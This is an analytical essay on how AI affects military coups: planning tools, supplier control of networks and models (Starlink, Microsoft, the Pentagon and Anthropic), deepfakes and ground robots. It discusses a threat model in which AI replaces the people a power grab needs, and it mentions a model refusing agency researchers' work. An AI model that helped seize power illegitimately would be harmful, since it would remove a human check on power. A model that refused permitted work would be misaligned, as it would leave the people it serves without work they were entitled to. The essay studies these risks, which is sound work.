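An undecided officer rarely sees the plan, so he judges the coup's chances mainly by what he can observe, such as who has joined and what the plotters have captured. A good plan could make the coup look stronger to him in the first hours, though the Turkish plotters' early successes in Istanbul did not win over the commanders who refused to join.

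Planners also have no authority to order an operation. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that an air battle manager, like any good staff officer, prepares options for a general, who has the right to choose among them. Plotters usually lack a superior with that right, and software that drafts an order does not give anyone a reason to obey it. AI would change coups much more if it could replace soldiers as well as staff.

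### Records and detection

Using an AI service can expose a plan. Investigators found Lee's questions to ChatGPT afterwards. *Conversational AI forensics* (2025) describes a method for recovering traces of use from ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. NDTV's *A Secret Chinese Campaign Was Exposed By 1 Mistake* reports that a Chinese law enforcement official used ChatGPT to plan and record a campaign against dissidents abroad, and that OpenAI noticed, banned the account and published its findings.

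Courts can also order companies to hand over records. The Insider's *В Страсбурге арестовали и отправили в психбольницу мужчину, спрашивавшего ChatGPT* describes Denis Alimov, a Russian officer who used Google Translate to communicate with an agent. American investigators obtained the logs with a warrant, and police arrested him in Colombia in 2024.

We only hear about the users who were caught, so we can't tell from these cases how often such plans go unnoticed. The risk also depends on who runs the model. A hosted model runs on a supplier's servers, and the supplier may keep logs and can withdraw the service. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can run without a supplier, although the ones small enough for a laptop did very badly in WARBENCH.

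A government could also use AI to look for plots. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a fictional scenario in which an automated system reports a citizen to the police because of his angry posts and online purchases. The police tell him that he can't argue with 99.9 per cent accuracy. There is no well-documented case of AI uncovering a coup plot. Nigeria's military arrested 16 officers in October 2025 and later confirmed that some had plotted to overthrow the president, according to Premium Times' *Nigerian military finally confirms coup plot to overthrow Tinubu's government*. Nothing public suggests that AI was involved in uncovering that plot.

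Because plotters are so rare, even a very accurate system could flag more loyal soldiers than plotters. In an army of 100,000 with 50 plotters, a system that classified both groups correctly 99.9 per cent of the time would flag nearly all the plotters, but also about 100 loyal soldiers, so about two thirds of its suspects would be innocent. At 99 per cent accuracy it would flag about 1,000 loyal soldiers, and fewer than one suspect in 20 would be a plotter. It would also be very hard to establish that a system was this accurate, since there are few known plots to test it on.

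False alarms could make a coup more likely, since officers who expect to be arrested have less to lose by joining one. A ruler who treated everyone on the list as a traitor might provoke loyal officers on it into plotting against him. The errors would do less harm if he used the list only to decide whom to investigate, but he would need enough trustworthy investigators to check about 150 people.

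Once a coup has begun, planning tools probably help the government more than the plotters. The government can use its staff openly, has lawful access to the army's data, and usually has more units to direct. This is an inference, since the public tests come mostly from American forces and none simulated a coup. The advantage would be smaller if the plotters had captured the headquarters where the tools run, or if the government couldn't tell which units were still loyal.

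A map can show an armoured column leaving its barracks without showing whose orders it is following. In Benin in 2025, drone footage might have shown the military command that something was wrong at the Togbin base before it sent a colonel there, but it probably would not have shown which soldiers had joined the mutiny.

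## Networks, data centres and AI models that a supplier controls

Armies often don't own the equipment that carries their messages and runs their software. The owner, or anyone able to coerce the owner, can cut off a force that depends on that equipment. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters could send soldiers to the broadcasters they wanted to silence, but a local army can't do that to a satellite operator or a data centre on another continent.

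### Myanmar: wire cutters before dawn

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi on 1 February 2021. At about 3 a.m. soldiers entered the offices of telecoms companies and broadcasters, according to the advocacy group Human Rights Myanmar. The New York Times reported, in an article carried by The Japan Times (2021), that they arrived with rifles and wire cutters, ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet, and cut some wires without knowing what they were for.

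The shutdown was patchy. Measurements collected in the Internet Society's *National shutdown* (2021) show that connectivity dropped at about 3:30 a.m. and fell further at about 6:50. At one point it was down to 26 per cent in Mandalay but still at 82 per cent in Yangon, the largest city, and many regions had lost none. The differences between providers suggest that Myanmar had no single kill switch, which would explain why soldiers had to visit the companies.

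The first nationwide shutdown ended the day it began, according to a dated list of orders that the Norwegian-owned operator Telenor (2021) received and published. Its chief executive said on 2 February that the network was running normally across Myanmar, according to Business Recorder's *Telenor's Myanmar telecoms network running as normal, CEO says*. The authorities then ordered operators to block Facebook on 4 February and Twitter and Instagram on the 5th, and to turn off all mobile data from the 6th to the 7th, though calls and text messages still worked. Telenor said it obeyed because of local law and to protect its staff, as the human rights statement *Myanmar* reported at the time.

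The army probably did not need the blackout to take power. The coup's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, was already commander-in-chief, so officers did not have to guess which side the army was on. Soldiers had also detained Suu Kyi and other political leaders in early-morning raids. The blackout may have stopped someone from calling on the public to resist, as Erdoğan did in Turkey, but most of the people who could have done so were in custody.

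Cutting the internet did less to suppress protest. Street protests grew during February even though the operators were by then turning off the internet every night. Fortune (2021) reported that Egypt's national shutdown in 2011 had drawn more people outdoors to find out what was happening. The nightly cuts also hurt the army, which has large business interests, by stopping international bank transactions.

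The army therefore moved towards blocking particular sites, which needs the operators' continuing help. It put Signal Corps officers in charge of the telecoms department. Telenor decided to leave, citing "continued pressure" to activate interception equipment. The lawyers' group LRWC (2022) warned that the sale of Telenor's business would put three of the country's four operators under the junta's direct control. In the months before the 2025–26 elections, the operators were blocking 93 per cent of attempts to reach the large independent news sites, according to Human Rights Myanmar. The state-owned operator MPT blocked every attempt, while a few private companies used weaker methods that skilled users could get around. Those companies' motives are unclear, but their weaker blocking looks rather like the slow driving and late messages of the South Korean officers in 2024.

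All this gave the army a great deal of control over what people could read, but not control of the country. Min Aung Hlaing became civilian president in April 2026, after heavily restricted elections, and the civil war his coup set off was still going on, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar leader says Starlink used by scam centres*.

### A supplier the army could not raid

The army's opponents turned instead to Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. By July 2026 about 80 of Myanmar's 330 townships had no other connection, according to DMG's *Starlink ban threatens communications for millions across Myanmar, including Arakan State* (2026). Starlink isn't officially available in Myanmar, so people smuggle in the terminals, which cost up to $8,500 each. Internazionale's *La ribellione indebolita dai capricci di Starlink* (2026) describes how rebels at the Maw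 Chi tungsten mine used it for air-raid warnings. A lookout near the airfield reported each take-off, and the miners took cover.

On 1 September 2026 an aircraft killed five people at the mine, and no warning had come. SpaceX had disconnected one of the terminals. Radio Free Asia's *No internet, no advance warning* (2026) reports a similar failure on 7 November, when bombs killed 11 people in a village in Kani Township. Local fighters had received a tip that the school was a target but could not pass it on, because the village had lost its Starlink connection. About a month earlier, another village had received a warning and emptied the target area in time. The rights group Athan estimates that SpaceX has cut off more than a fifth of the Starlink devices in Myanmar since June.

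SpaceX has not publicly explained its decision. It told some aid workers that it was trying, under pressure from Washington, to disconnect the online fraud centres that also use Starlink. A local dealer told DMG that SpaceX was switching off terminals wherever it had not authorised the service. By either explanation, the decision had little to do with the civil war, but it cut the army's opponents off from a network that the army could not reach.

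### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army depends on the same company. In autumn 2022, Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage around Beryslav, in the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were trying to surround a Russian force. This account comes from a Reuters investigation based on unnamed sources, summarised in The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. The order affected at least 100 terminals, according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*, and coverage cells went dark on the company's internal maps. Drones lost their connections and artillery crews struggled to find targets. A Ukrainian official told Reuters that the encirclement failed, which implies that the troops had no adequate substitute ready in time.

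A second case, in October 2026, involved Starshield, the version of the network for military and government customers. From 14 October, Starshield terminals on Ukrainian drones lost their connection above about 160 kilometres an hour, though the analyst Michael Kofman put the cut-off at roughly 130. A Ukrainian communications specialist quoted in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) said the armed forces had no warning and that the limit disrupted a number of missions. Drones that chase incoming missiles have to fly fast, and Ukrainian officials said the limit let some Russian missiles through. The limit ended on 24 October.

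It is still unclear who gave the order. Musk wrote on 14 October that the US military and ultimately the president decide any limits on Starshield. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth denied that the Pentagon had withdrawn anything. El Cronista's *Elon Musk holds a switch over the war in Ukraine* reported that some American officials told The Wall Street Journal that Musk had acted alone, while another source said he had first spoken to President Trump. KJZZ's *Musk says SpaceX did restrict Starlink* (2026) reported that, on the day service returned, Musk acknowledged closing a "loophole" that had let Ukraine use ordinary Starlink for attacks. He still maintained that the government controlled Starshield. Trump told reporters that he wouldn't say who was responsible even if he knew.

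For more than a week, Ukraine's wartime government could not find out whom it had to persuade to restore Starlink service. Its ambassador was waiting for answers from both the Pentagon and SpaceX. The defence minister later credited "direct dialogue" with Washington for the restoration, according to Business Standard's *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed curbs after Ukraine service restored*.

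The available substitutes were poor. An analyst told The Insider that drones that lost ordinary Starlink service near the Russian border had switched to other links, including mobile networks with Russian SIM cards. Such links may be adequate for a slow drone over a town. Musk said that without Starlink the Ukrainian front would "collapse immediately". He has an interest in stressing his product's importance, but Ukraine's alarm over a speed limit alone suggests he is roughly right.

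### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian identified the unit as Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for military intelligence. In early August the newspaper, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported that Unit 8200 kept a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft decided that this broke its rule against mass surveillance of civilians.

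Microsoft's decision came about seven weeks after the first reports. According to The Guardian, the unit had moved the archive out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August story and was planning to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft's other contracts with the Israeli military continued. The withdrawal may have mattered as a precedent, but the unit had plenty of notice and could turn to another supplier.

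Microsoft also learned of the problem from journalists. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the stored material, out of respect for customers' privacy. A cloud company that does not look at what its customers store will usually be among the last to learn that one of them is planning a coup.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon tried to drop Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, as a supplier after a dispute over how it could use the model. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded to be allowed to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, recounts that Anthropic held to two limits in its contract: no fully autonomous weapons and no mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which allowed him to bar its products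 from defence contracts. No American company had publicly received that label before.

Most use of Claude continued at first. American forces still used it in the war against Iran, inside the Maven targeting system, despite a government-wide ban, because it was too deeply built into classified systems to take out. The Pentagon gave itself until 30 September, almost seven months after the designation, to end all its dealings with Anthropic. Rival models existed throughout, so the delay roughly indicates how long a very large organisation takes to replace one model with another. The minimum may be shorter, since the Pentagon could choose its own deadline.

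In late August a federal judge in California ruled that one of the two designations was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the law behind the first designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law behind the second covers the risk that "any person" might interfere with a system. The dissenting judge thought that the second law, like the first, requires malicious intent.

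Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse wrote that a rehearing was likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the California injunction blocks one designation, while the other remains in effect.

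The appeal also depended on how a supplier can affect a model it has already delivered. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version for government users, after deployment. The judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, a problem that Anthropic later fixed. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court found reasonable the Pentagon's fear that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

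A supplier therefore has two kinds of control. It can switch a service off, but someone must decide to do this during the coup and have a working connection to carry it out. It can also train a model beforehand to refuse certain work. Under Anthropic's published constitution, for example, Claude should refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, though the company says this document does not necessarily apply to its military models. A trained refusal needs no such decision and would still work if soldiers occupied the supplier's offices.

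### When compute is a chokepoint

Compute, meaning the processors and data centres on which AI models run, is a chokepoint in a coup only if losing it can decide the outcome before the coup is over. Three lengths of time matter here. Let T be the number of hours the coup lasts, c the hours a supplier needs to find out, decide and cut the service, and r the hours its users then need to find a replacement. If c is longer than T, the supplier might as well not exist. Otherwise the users go without the service for

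min(r, T − c) hours.

The Turkish coup attempt lasted about ten hours, from the first moves to the surrender on the Bosphorus bridge. A supplier that cut off service four hours into a coup of that length would leave the plotters without it for the remaining six hours if a replacement took days, but for only one hour if they could switch in an hour. A supplier that took seven weeks, as Microsoft did, would act too late to have any effect. In Ukraine, by contrast, the limit came without warning, and ten days were not enough to find a full substitute.

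Soldiers can also replace a service with something worse. Staff officers who lose a planning model can go back to maps and telephones, as every staff did until recently, so r for planning may be very short. It would be much longer for a force that relied on AI for work it no longer had the people to do, such as flying hundreds of drones at once. No known coup has depended on a hosted model, so compute, unlike the president's whereabouts, has not yet been a chokepoint.

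The supplier also has to know whom to cut off. In Kherson, SpaceX switched off coverage by area, which works when the two armies are on different sides of a front. In a coup, both sides are in the same city and may use the service under the same contract, since they belong to the same army. SpaceX's experience in Myanmar shows how hard it is to separate users, even with months to do it. A coalition of 255 civil society groups complained that measures against fraud centres were disconnecting schools and hospitals, and offered to help the company verify who owned each terminal.

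A supplier may be unable to tell which side is breaking the law. After President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea, a supplier would have had about two and a half hours to withhold its services from his troops before the National Assembly voted. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule on the declaration. A company lawyer consulted at 11 p.m. would probably have advised waiting, particularly because the president was the lawful customer.

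Ordinary messaging services raise the same difficulty. The Turkish plotters ran much of their Istanbul operation through WhatsApp, whose American owner could have suspended their accounts. But WhatsApp had encrypted its messages earlier that year so the company could not read them, and someone would have had to tell it during the coup which accounts to suspend.

### Software that needs no supplier

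Plotters who expected to lose access to a hosted model could instead use an open-weight one, which nobody can withdraw once its files are on a local machine. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, points out that the leading Chinese models are open-weight, that export controls do not cover them, and that they do not have to run in facilities that a single government controls.

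Plotters are then limited by their hardware. Models small enough to run on a laptop plan poorly, and the stronger open-weight ones need servers that someone must buy, install and power before the coup. An army may already have such servers, but a group of colonels acting in secret probably doesn't, and buying them would leave records. If the government was right to drop its claim about ClaudeGov, a proprietary model on a customer's own classified network can be as hard for its supplier to switch off as an open-weight one.

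Some weapons now carry their own processors. Vision of Humanity reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout drones can recognise 64 types of military equipment and continue an attack after losing GPS or their radio link, and that Russian V2U drones find targets using an onboard Nvidia chip. Cutting a network would not stop drones like these once they were in the air.

Drones that identify their own targets seem less suited to a coup than to a war between two countries. Both sides in a coup usually have the same kinds of tanks, and a drone that can recognise a tank cannot detect which side its crew is on. Someone has to supply that information, which changes by the hour during a coup. Plotters could paint markings on their vehicles, but they would have to change them whenever a unit switched sides. They could also program the drones to attack everything in a given area, but indiscriminate attacks would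 give wavering officers a good reason to resist.

### Drones against data centres

Force can also stop a service without anyone's consent. In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon Web Services said that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

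Amazon divides its Emirati region into three zones so that customers' systems can keep working if one fails. When two were badly impaired, storage and computing services failed for many customers, although the third zone kept running. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world, which is easier and faster for companies that already keep copies elsewhere.

Spreading a service over several buildings protects it well against accidents. If two sites are each down 1 per cent of the time, and their failures are unrelated, both will be down together 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. This figure does not hold for an attack, because an attacker can target both sites at once. A government that wants its systems to survive an attack on the capital can keep a copy abroad, but then it depends on an international connection and on the country that hosts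 the copy.

### Who gains

Network operators with staff in the country generally obey armed men, and cannot reasonably be expected to refuse, so whoever commands the soldiers in an operator's office has the advantage on local networks. In Myanmar the whole army was behind the coup. A smaller group would have found it harder to reach every company by early morning.

Relying on a foreign supplier probably shifts the advantage to the sitting government, which holds the contracts, is recognised by other states and can ask openly for help. Plotters who approach the supplier in advance risk exposure. The government benefits only if one of its members is free to contact the supplier and the supplier can be reached at night. This advantage also gives no protection against a self-coup, because the usurper already holds the contracts.

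Suppliers have gained a good deal of power. Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, argues that the armed forces are no longer the only, or even the main, coercive threat to democratic institutions, and that the new threats include "super-empowered individuals". Musk fits that description, given his decisions over Kherson and Myanmar, but his power in those cases was to withhold a service. Coup plotters need people to follow their orders, and SpaceX could not give orders to a Ukrainian brigade, even though it could leave the brigade without a connection.

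Governments can also put pressure on suppliers based in their own countries. SpaceX cited pressure from Washington in the Myanmar case, and the Pentagon used procurement law against Anthropic when the company would not drop its limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the appeals court treated as a risk any supplier's potential to deny, disrupt or limit functions the government considers necessary. A company that reserves the right to refuse service to a usurper could fall under that definition. The supplier's home government may therefore gain the most from a coup abroad, since it could help settle the outcome without sending aircraft the way Nigeria did to Benin.

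If a leader attempted a self-coup in the supplier's own country, the company would be as vulnerable as the operators in Yangon were. Soldiers could shut its data centres without any technical knowledge. Keeping the data centres running for the usurper would be harder, because a large AI service needs engineers who are willing to come to work.

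## Fabricated announcements and false reports of coups

In Turkey in 2016, the plotters sent soldiers into the state television studio and forced a newsreader to read their declaration. Today a person with a laptop can generate a video of a newsreader reading such a declaration in a studio. This is a deepfake, a video, image or sound recording made or altered with AI to pass for real. If deepfakes worked as well as real broadcasts, plotters would not need to seize a television station.

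Deepfakes could affect a coup by leading officers to believe a false announcement, or to doubt a true one because they know how easily someone could have faked it. There is little evidence for either effect, and no deepfake is known to have decided a coup attempt. One of the two cases discussed here involved a video that was probably genuine, and the other did not involve a coup attempt.

### Gabon, January 2019

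Gabon's President Ali Bongo had a stroke in Saudi Arabia on 24 October 2018 and went to Morocco to recover. On 31 December the government released a recorded New Year's address. Critics noticed that it was unusually short, and that Bongo slurred his words and his right hand seemed stiff, according to AFP's *Gabon foils coup attempt, with ailing president out of country* (2019). *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) recounts that many people on social media, including the politician Bruno Moubamba, declared the video a deepfake. They suspected the government of hiding that Bongo was gravely ill or dead.

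A week later, soldiers seized the state radio and television building in the capital, Libreville. At 6:30 a.m. their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang of the Republican Guard, read out a statement calling the address "shameful". It said the speech had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to rule, according to DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019). Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* quotes the soldiers condemning the people around the president for displaying "a patient deprived of many of his physical and mental faculties".

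That complaint makes sense only if the man on the screen really was Bongo. Even so, Gabon has become a standard example of the harm deepfakes can do. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) says that an allegation of fakery helped to spur the coup attempt. The rumour may have added to the unrest, but it is not among the soldiers' quoted reasons. The soldiers also had older grievances, including the violence after the 2016 election.

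Experts consulted in March 2019 said they could not be certain whether the video was a deepfake. Ajder and colleagues, whose company advised on the case, report that later forensic analysis found no signs of manipulation. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes how Bongo looked in the video to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery. Finding no traces of editing does not prove a video is genuine, but Bongo later appeared in public, so the simplest explanation is that the government filmed him while he was ill.

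The coup attempt was over within hours. Gendarmes stormed the building, killed two of the plotters and freed the staff. According to Janes, the government claimed to have the situation under control by 10:30 a.m. Three of the soldiers later received 15-year prison sentences.

The plotters broadcast from a real studio, and nobody seems to have doubted that they were soldiers. They failed because few armed people supported them. The Egmont Institute's *Tensions running high in Gabon* describes a small group of junior officers who had no support in the military hierarchy and did not control the Republican Guard's weapons. Obiang called on soldiers and young people to rise up, but only about 300 people gathered outside the station, and police soon dispersed them. The rest of the Republican Guard took up positions around the city in support of the government.

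Soldiers in Gabon made another dawn broadcast in August 2023, and this time they overthrew Bongo. According to L'Union (2023), the speaker was a colonel representing officers from across the defence and security forces. In Global Voices' *Military officers seize power in Gabon following disputed elections* (2023), a Gabonese journalist said that nobody in the ranks had objected, and inferred that the forces had agreed beforehand. If so, the officers were announcing a takeover that the forces already backed. A deepfake could have copied either broadcast, but it could not have created the support that made the second announcement true.

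In 2019 the government also made checking harder by shutting down the internet for 28 hours. During the shutdown, social media users and news organisations spread false reports that the army had taken the capital and that Obiang was dead.

### France, December 2025

On 9 December 2025 a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted an AI-generated news report on TikTok, and soon afterwards on Facebook. In it, a reporter for an invented channel called Live 24 stood near the Eiffel Tower and announced that an unnamed colonel was leading a coup and might have deposed President Emmanuel Macron. *Burkinabe teen behind viral French 'coup' video has no regrets*, an AFP interview with the boy in Modern Ghana, reports more than 12 million views, while Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French 'coup'* reports more than 16 million.

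Macron learned of the video on Sunday 14 December, when an African head of state wrote to ask him what was happening in France. Nordstrom (2025) reports that Macron was amused at first, then had his staff ask Facebook's owner, Meta, to remove it. Meta refused, saying the video did not break its rules. It was still online on Wednesday morning, with a small label warning that it might have been digitally created or altered. The boy deleted it after French journalists began contacting him.

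Action that comes after a three-day refusal would be far too late in a coup, since the Turkish attempt was over in about ten hours. The French government has since used the video to argue for new powers. A bill's impact study, which the Sénat published, cites the video as an example of content that could do serious harm, particularly during political or social instability.

The African leader is the only official known to have taken the report seriously, and he asked Macron about it, reportedly in a direct message on Facebook. He had some reason to worry, because only a week earlier soldiers in Benin had announced on television that they had removed their president. No French soldier is known to have acted on the report. French officers could check it by looking around their own barracks or turning on a real news channel.

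The boy told AFP that he made the video to earn advertising money and "to scare people". It earned him seven euros. The case shows that a false report of a coup can reach millions of people at almost no cost, but it does not show that such a report can make an army act. No plotters were waiting to take advantage of the video, so it is a weak test of what a deepfake could do during a real attempt.

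### Believing what others believe

A deepfake can influence even an officer who doesn't believe it, because he may expect other officers to believe it. As in Singh's coordination game, he cares about what they will do.

In the earlier example, a coup wins if six of ten equal units join. Suppose three have joined and a fake video shows all ten commanders declaring their support. One of the other seven commanders knows the video is fake because he never declared support. If he joins, the coup needs only two of the remaining six. If he thinks each of them has a 40 per cent chance of believing the video and joining, the coup's chance of success with his help is about 77 per cent. With the stakes used earlier, he joins even though he knows the video is fake. If he thinks each has only a 10 per cent chance, the coup's chance of success falls to about 11 per cent, and he stays out.

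He can also telephone. Suppose an officer who cannot tell whether the video is real calls some of the other nine commanders at random, and that each answers truthfully. The chance that his first call reaches one of the three rebels is one in three. The chance that his first two calls both do is

3/9 × 2/8 = 1/12,

or about 8 per cent, and for three calls it is about 1 per cent. A claim that the whole army has risen is therefore easy to disprove while the telephones work and people answer them. In Benin, a lieutenant colonel said he had congratulated the coup's leader after two calls went unanswered.

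AI can imitate a colleague's voice, so an incoming call is now weaker evidence of who is calling. An officer is harder to deceive if he calls back on a number he already knows. He can also confirm an order with his immediate superior in person, but this works badly if the superior is one of the plotters or their prisoner. There seem to be no published experiments on how well soldiers would make such checks under pressure, but false orders are much older than AI, and commanders in several of the coups described above telephoned one another. In Turkey in 2016, a corps commander refused to send troops even though the plotters told him that the general staff had ordered it.

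Private checks, however, cannot make it common knowledge that the video is false. A public denial can, which is one reason a real broadcaster still matters. In March 2026 an AI-generated bulletin that looked like Burkina Faso's state television news announced that the country was sending two infantry battalions to Tehran. According to allAfrica's *How a Disinformation Network Is Destabilising the Alliance of Sahel States*, the broadcaster quickly disowned it, though one post carrying the clip still passed 500,000 views. The broadcaster could do this because the government still controlled it. If soldiers had held the studio, a denial would have had to come from elsewhere.

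Unlike a deepfake, a broadcast from a captured station also shows that the plotters had enough armed people to take a building the government wanted to keep, and that nobody has yet removed them. This may be weak evidence of their strength, as in Gabon in 2019, but it is still better evidence than a video that one amateur could have made. Easily made fakes therefore probably make a real channel more valuable, especially to a government trying to refute them. This is an inference from how coordination works, since nobody has compared real and fabricated announcements during a coup.

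### Doubting what is true

An officer who saw a video call like President Erdoğan's today might wonder whether the president's staff had fabricated it to hide his capture.

How much this should worry him depends on how likely such a fake is. Suppose that before the call he thinks the president is equally likely to be free or captured. A free president would appear on television with a probability of 0.9, and if the president had been captured, his side would put out a convincing fake with probability f. After seeing the call, the officer should put the chance that the president is free at

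0.9 / (0.9 + f).

If f is 0.01, the answer is 99 per cent. If f is 0.3, it falls to 75 per cent, even though the call is the same. The spread of deepfakes could therefore make a true message less convincing even if nobody fakes anything that night. A live interview with a presenter whom viewers already trust lowers f, because the presenter would have to be deceived or take part in the deception.

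The best experimental evidence on this kind of doubt comes from American politics. If people know that fakes are common, a politician can keep some support by dismissing a true story as fake, which is called the liar's dividend. Schiff and colleagues tested this in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched real offensive remarks by a former politician. Some then saw an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as false and misleading or the video as a deepfake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

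Both versions of the claim reduced opposition to the politician when participants saw a written report. In the first experiment, the share who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. When participants saw a video, the claims had no significant effect in three of four tests. The exception was the version blaming opponents, in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues suggest this may have been because more people had heard of deepfakes by then, or because the midterm elections had just made voters more partisan.

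The evidence that participants stopped believing the stories is less clear. Earlier experiments found no significant change in belief. The last one asked more precisely whether the politician had made the remark, and the share who thought so fell from 44 per cent to about 36 per cent, again for written reports. In another experiment, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim removed most of the gain in support.

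These results apply only loosely to soldiers. The participants were civilians judging embarrassing remarks by politicians who no longer held office. They risked nothing by being wrong, and their answers did not depend on what anyone else believed. An officer in a coup has far stronger reasons to check and may know people who were present. But he has less time, and a small loss of confidence can matter more to him. In the ten-unit example, a commander who thought each of the others 60 per cent likely to join gave the coup about a 73 per cent chance. If a claim of fakery lowers the 60 per cent figure by 8 points, as in the last experiment, his estimate of the coup's chances falls to about 55 per cent, close to the point where he would stay out.

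The finding about video is also four years old, and it depends on people's belief that video is hard to fake, which has probably weakened. After riots in France on 17 October 2026, Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated images of the riots. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he did not identify which images he meant, so people could doubt genuine recordings of the violence as well.

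A ruler can overcome such doubts by appearing in public. In March 2026 dozens of TikTok videos claimed that Burkina Faso's leader, Captain Ibrahim Traoré, was under arrest on President Trump's orders. They drew more than 3 million views in total, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Ibrahim Traoré «arrêté par Trump»* (2026). Traoré attended a cabinet meeting on 19 March and celebrations for the end of Ramadan the next day. Bongo was still recovering in Morocco when the soldiers tried to overthrow him in January 2019. He flew home for a day the following week, but the ceremony he attended was closed to the media and the public, according to the Egmont Institute. Even a healthy ruler who is in the country may be unable to appear in public during a coup, because doing so would show the soldiers looking for him where he is. He may then have to rely on video just when officers most need to know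 whether it is real.

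## Would AI let a few people seize power without soldiers?

A fabricated announcement can help plotters only by persuading officers to join them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a much larger change, in which plotters would need hardly any officers or soldiers because AI systems would do work that otherwise needs many human supporters.

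The argument is that anyone who wants to seize power today needs many people to cooperate, but advanced AI could replace those people with systems that could answer to one person or a small group. The rest of society might then be unable to respond in time.

Davidson and his co-authors consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and labourers. They wrote in April 2025 that such AI was far beyond existing systems, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

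### How many people have to cooperate

Forethought points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and argues that people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power. The failed attempts in Algiers, Turkey and South Korea support this, because French conscripts, Turkish corps commanders and South Korean special forces all held back.

Successful plotters have often needed only a small part of the army. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, drawing on Singh, says that a tenth of the armed forces can be enough if the others think everyone has accepted the new leader. If so, replacing soldiers with machines might save plotters less effort than it seems.

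But the other nine tenths cooperate too, by staying in their barracks that night and taking orders from the new government afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back. He thinks AI could weaken this check by replacing the people a government needs to function. Replacing them would take far more machines than replacing a few battalions, and the machines would have to work for years.

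### What ground robots do in Ukraine

The best evidence on replacing soldiers comes from Ukraine, where machines increasingly hold the front line (Livingstone, *'We don't have infantry'*, 2026). In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with armed ground vehicles and aerial drones. The machines overran the positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter with no Ukrainians on the battlefield, according to Severini's *War by Other Means* (2026).

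Another brigade took prisoners this way in the summer of 2025. After its infantry had twice failed to take a Russian position, the brigade sent four remotely controlled vehicles, each carrying more than 27 kilograms of explosives. The first blew up the entrance. When the second stopped outside the bunker, the Russians inside wrote on a piece of cardboard that they were surrendering. This is the brigade's account, as reported in TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*. A source in the brigade's robot company told AFP that the company had made more than 100 such attacks.

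Ukraine's ground robots mostly deliver supplies or evacuate the wounded. They carried out 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. In *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026), Bidochko found that supply and evacuation made up about 95 per cent of one brigade's robot tasks, and combat only 2 per cent.

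Larger robot attacks may be harder. Russian sources say that on about 28 October 2026 Ukraine sent 28 robots, some with grenade launchers and some packed with explosives, against positions near Lyman, but that reconnaissance spotted them and drones destroyed them. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November, so the number and the result are uncertain.

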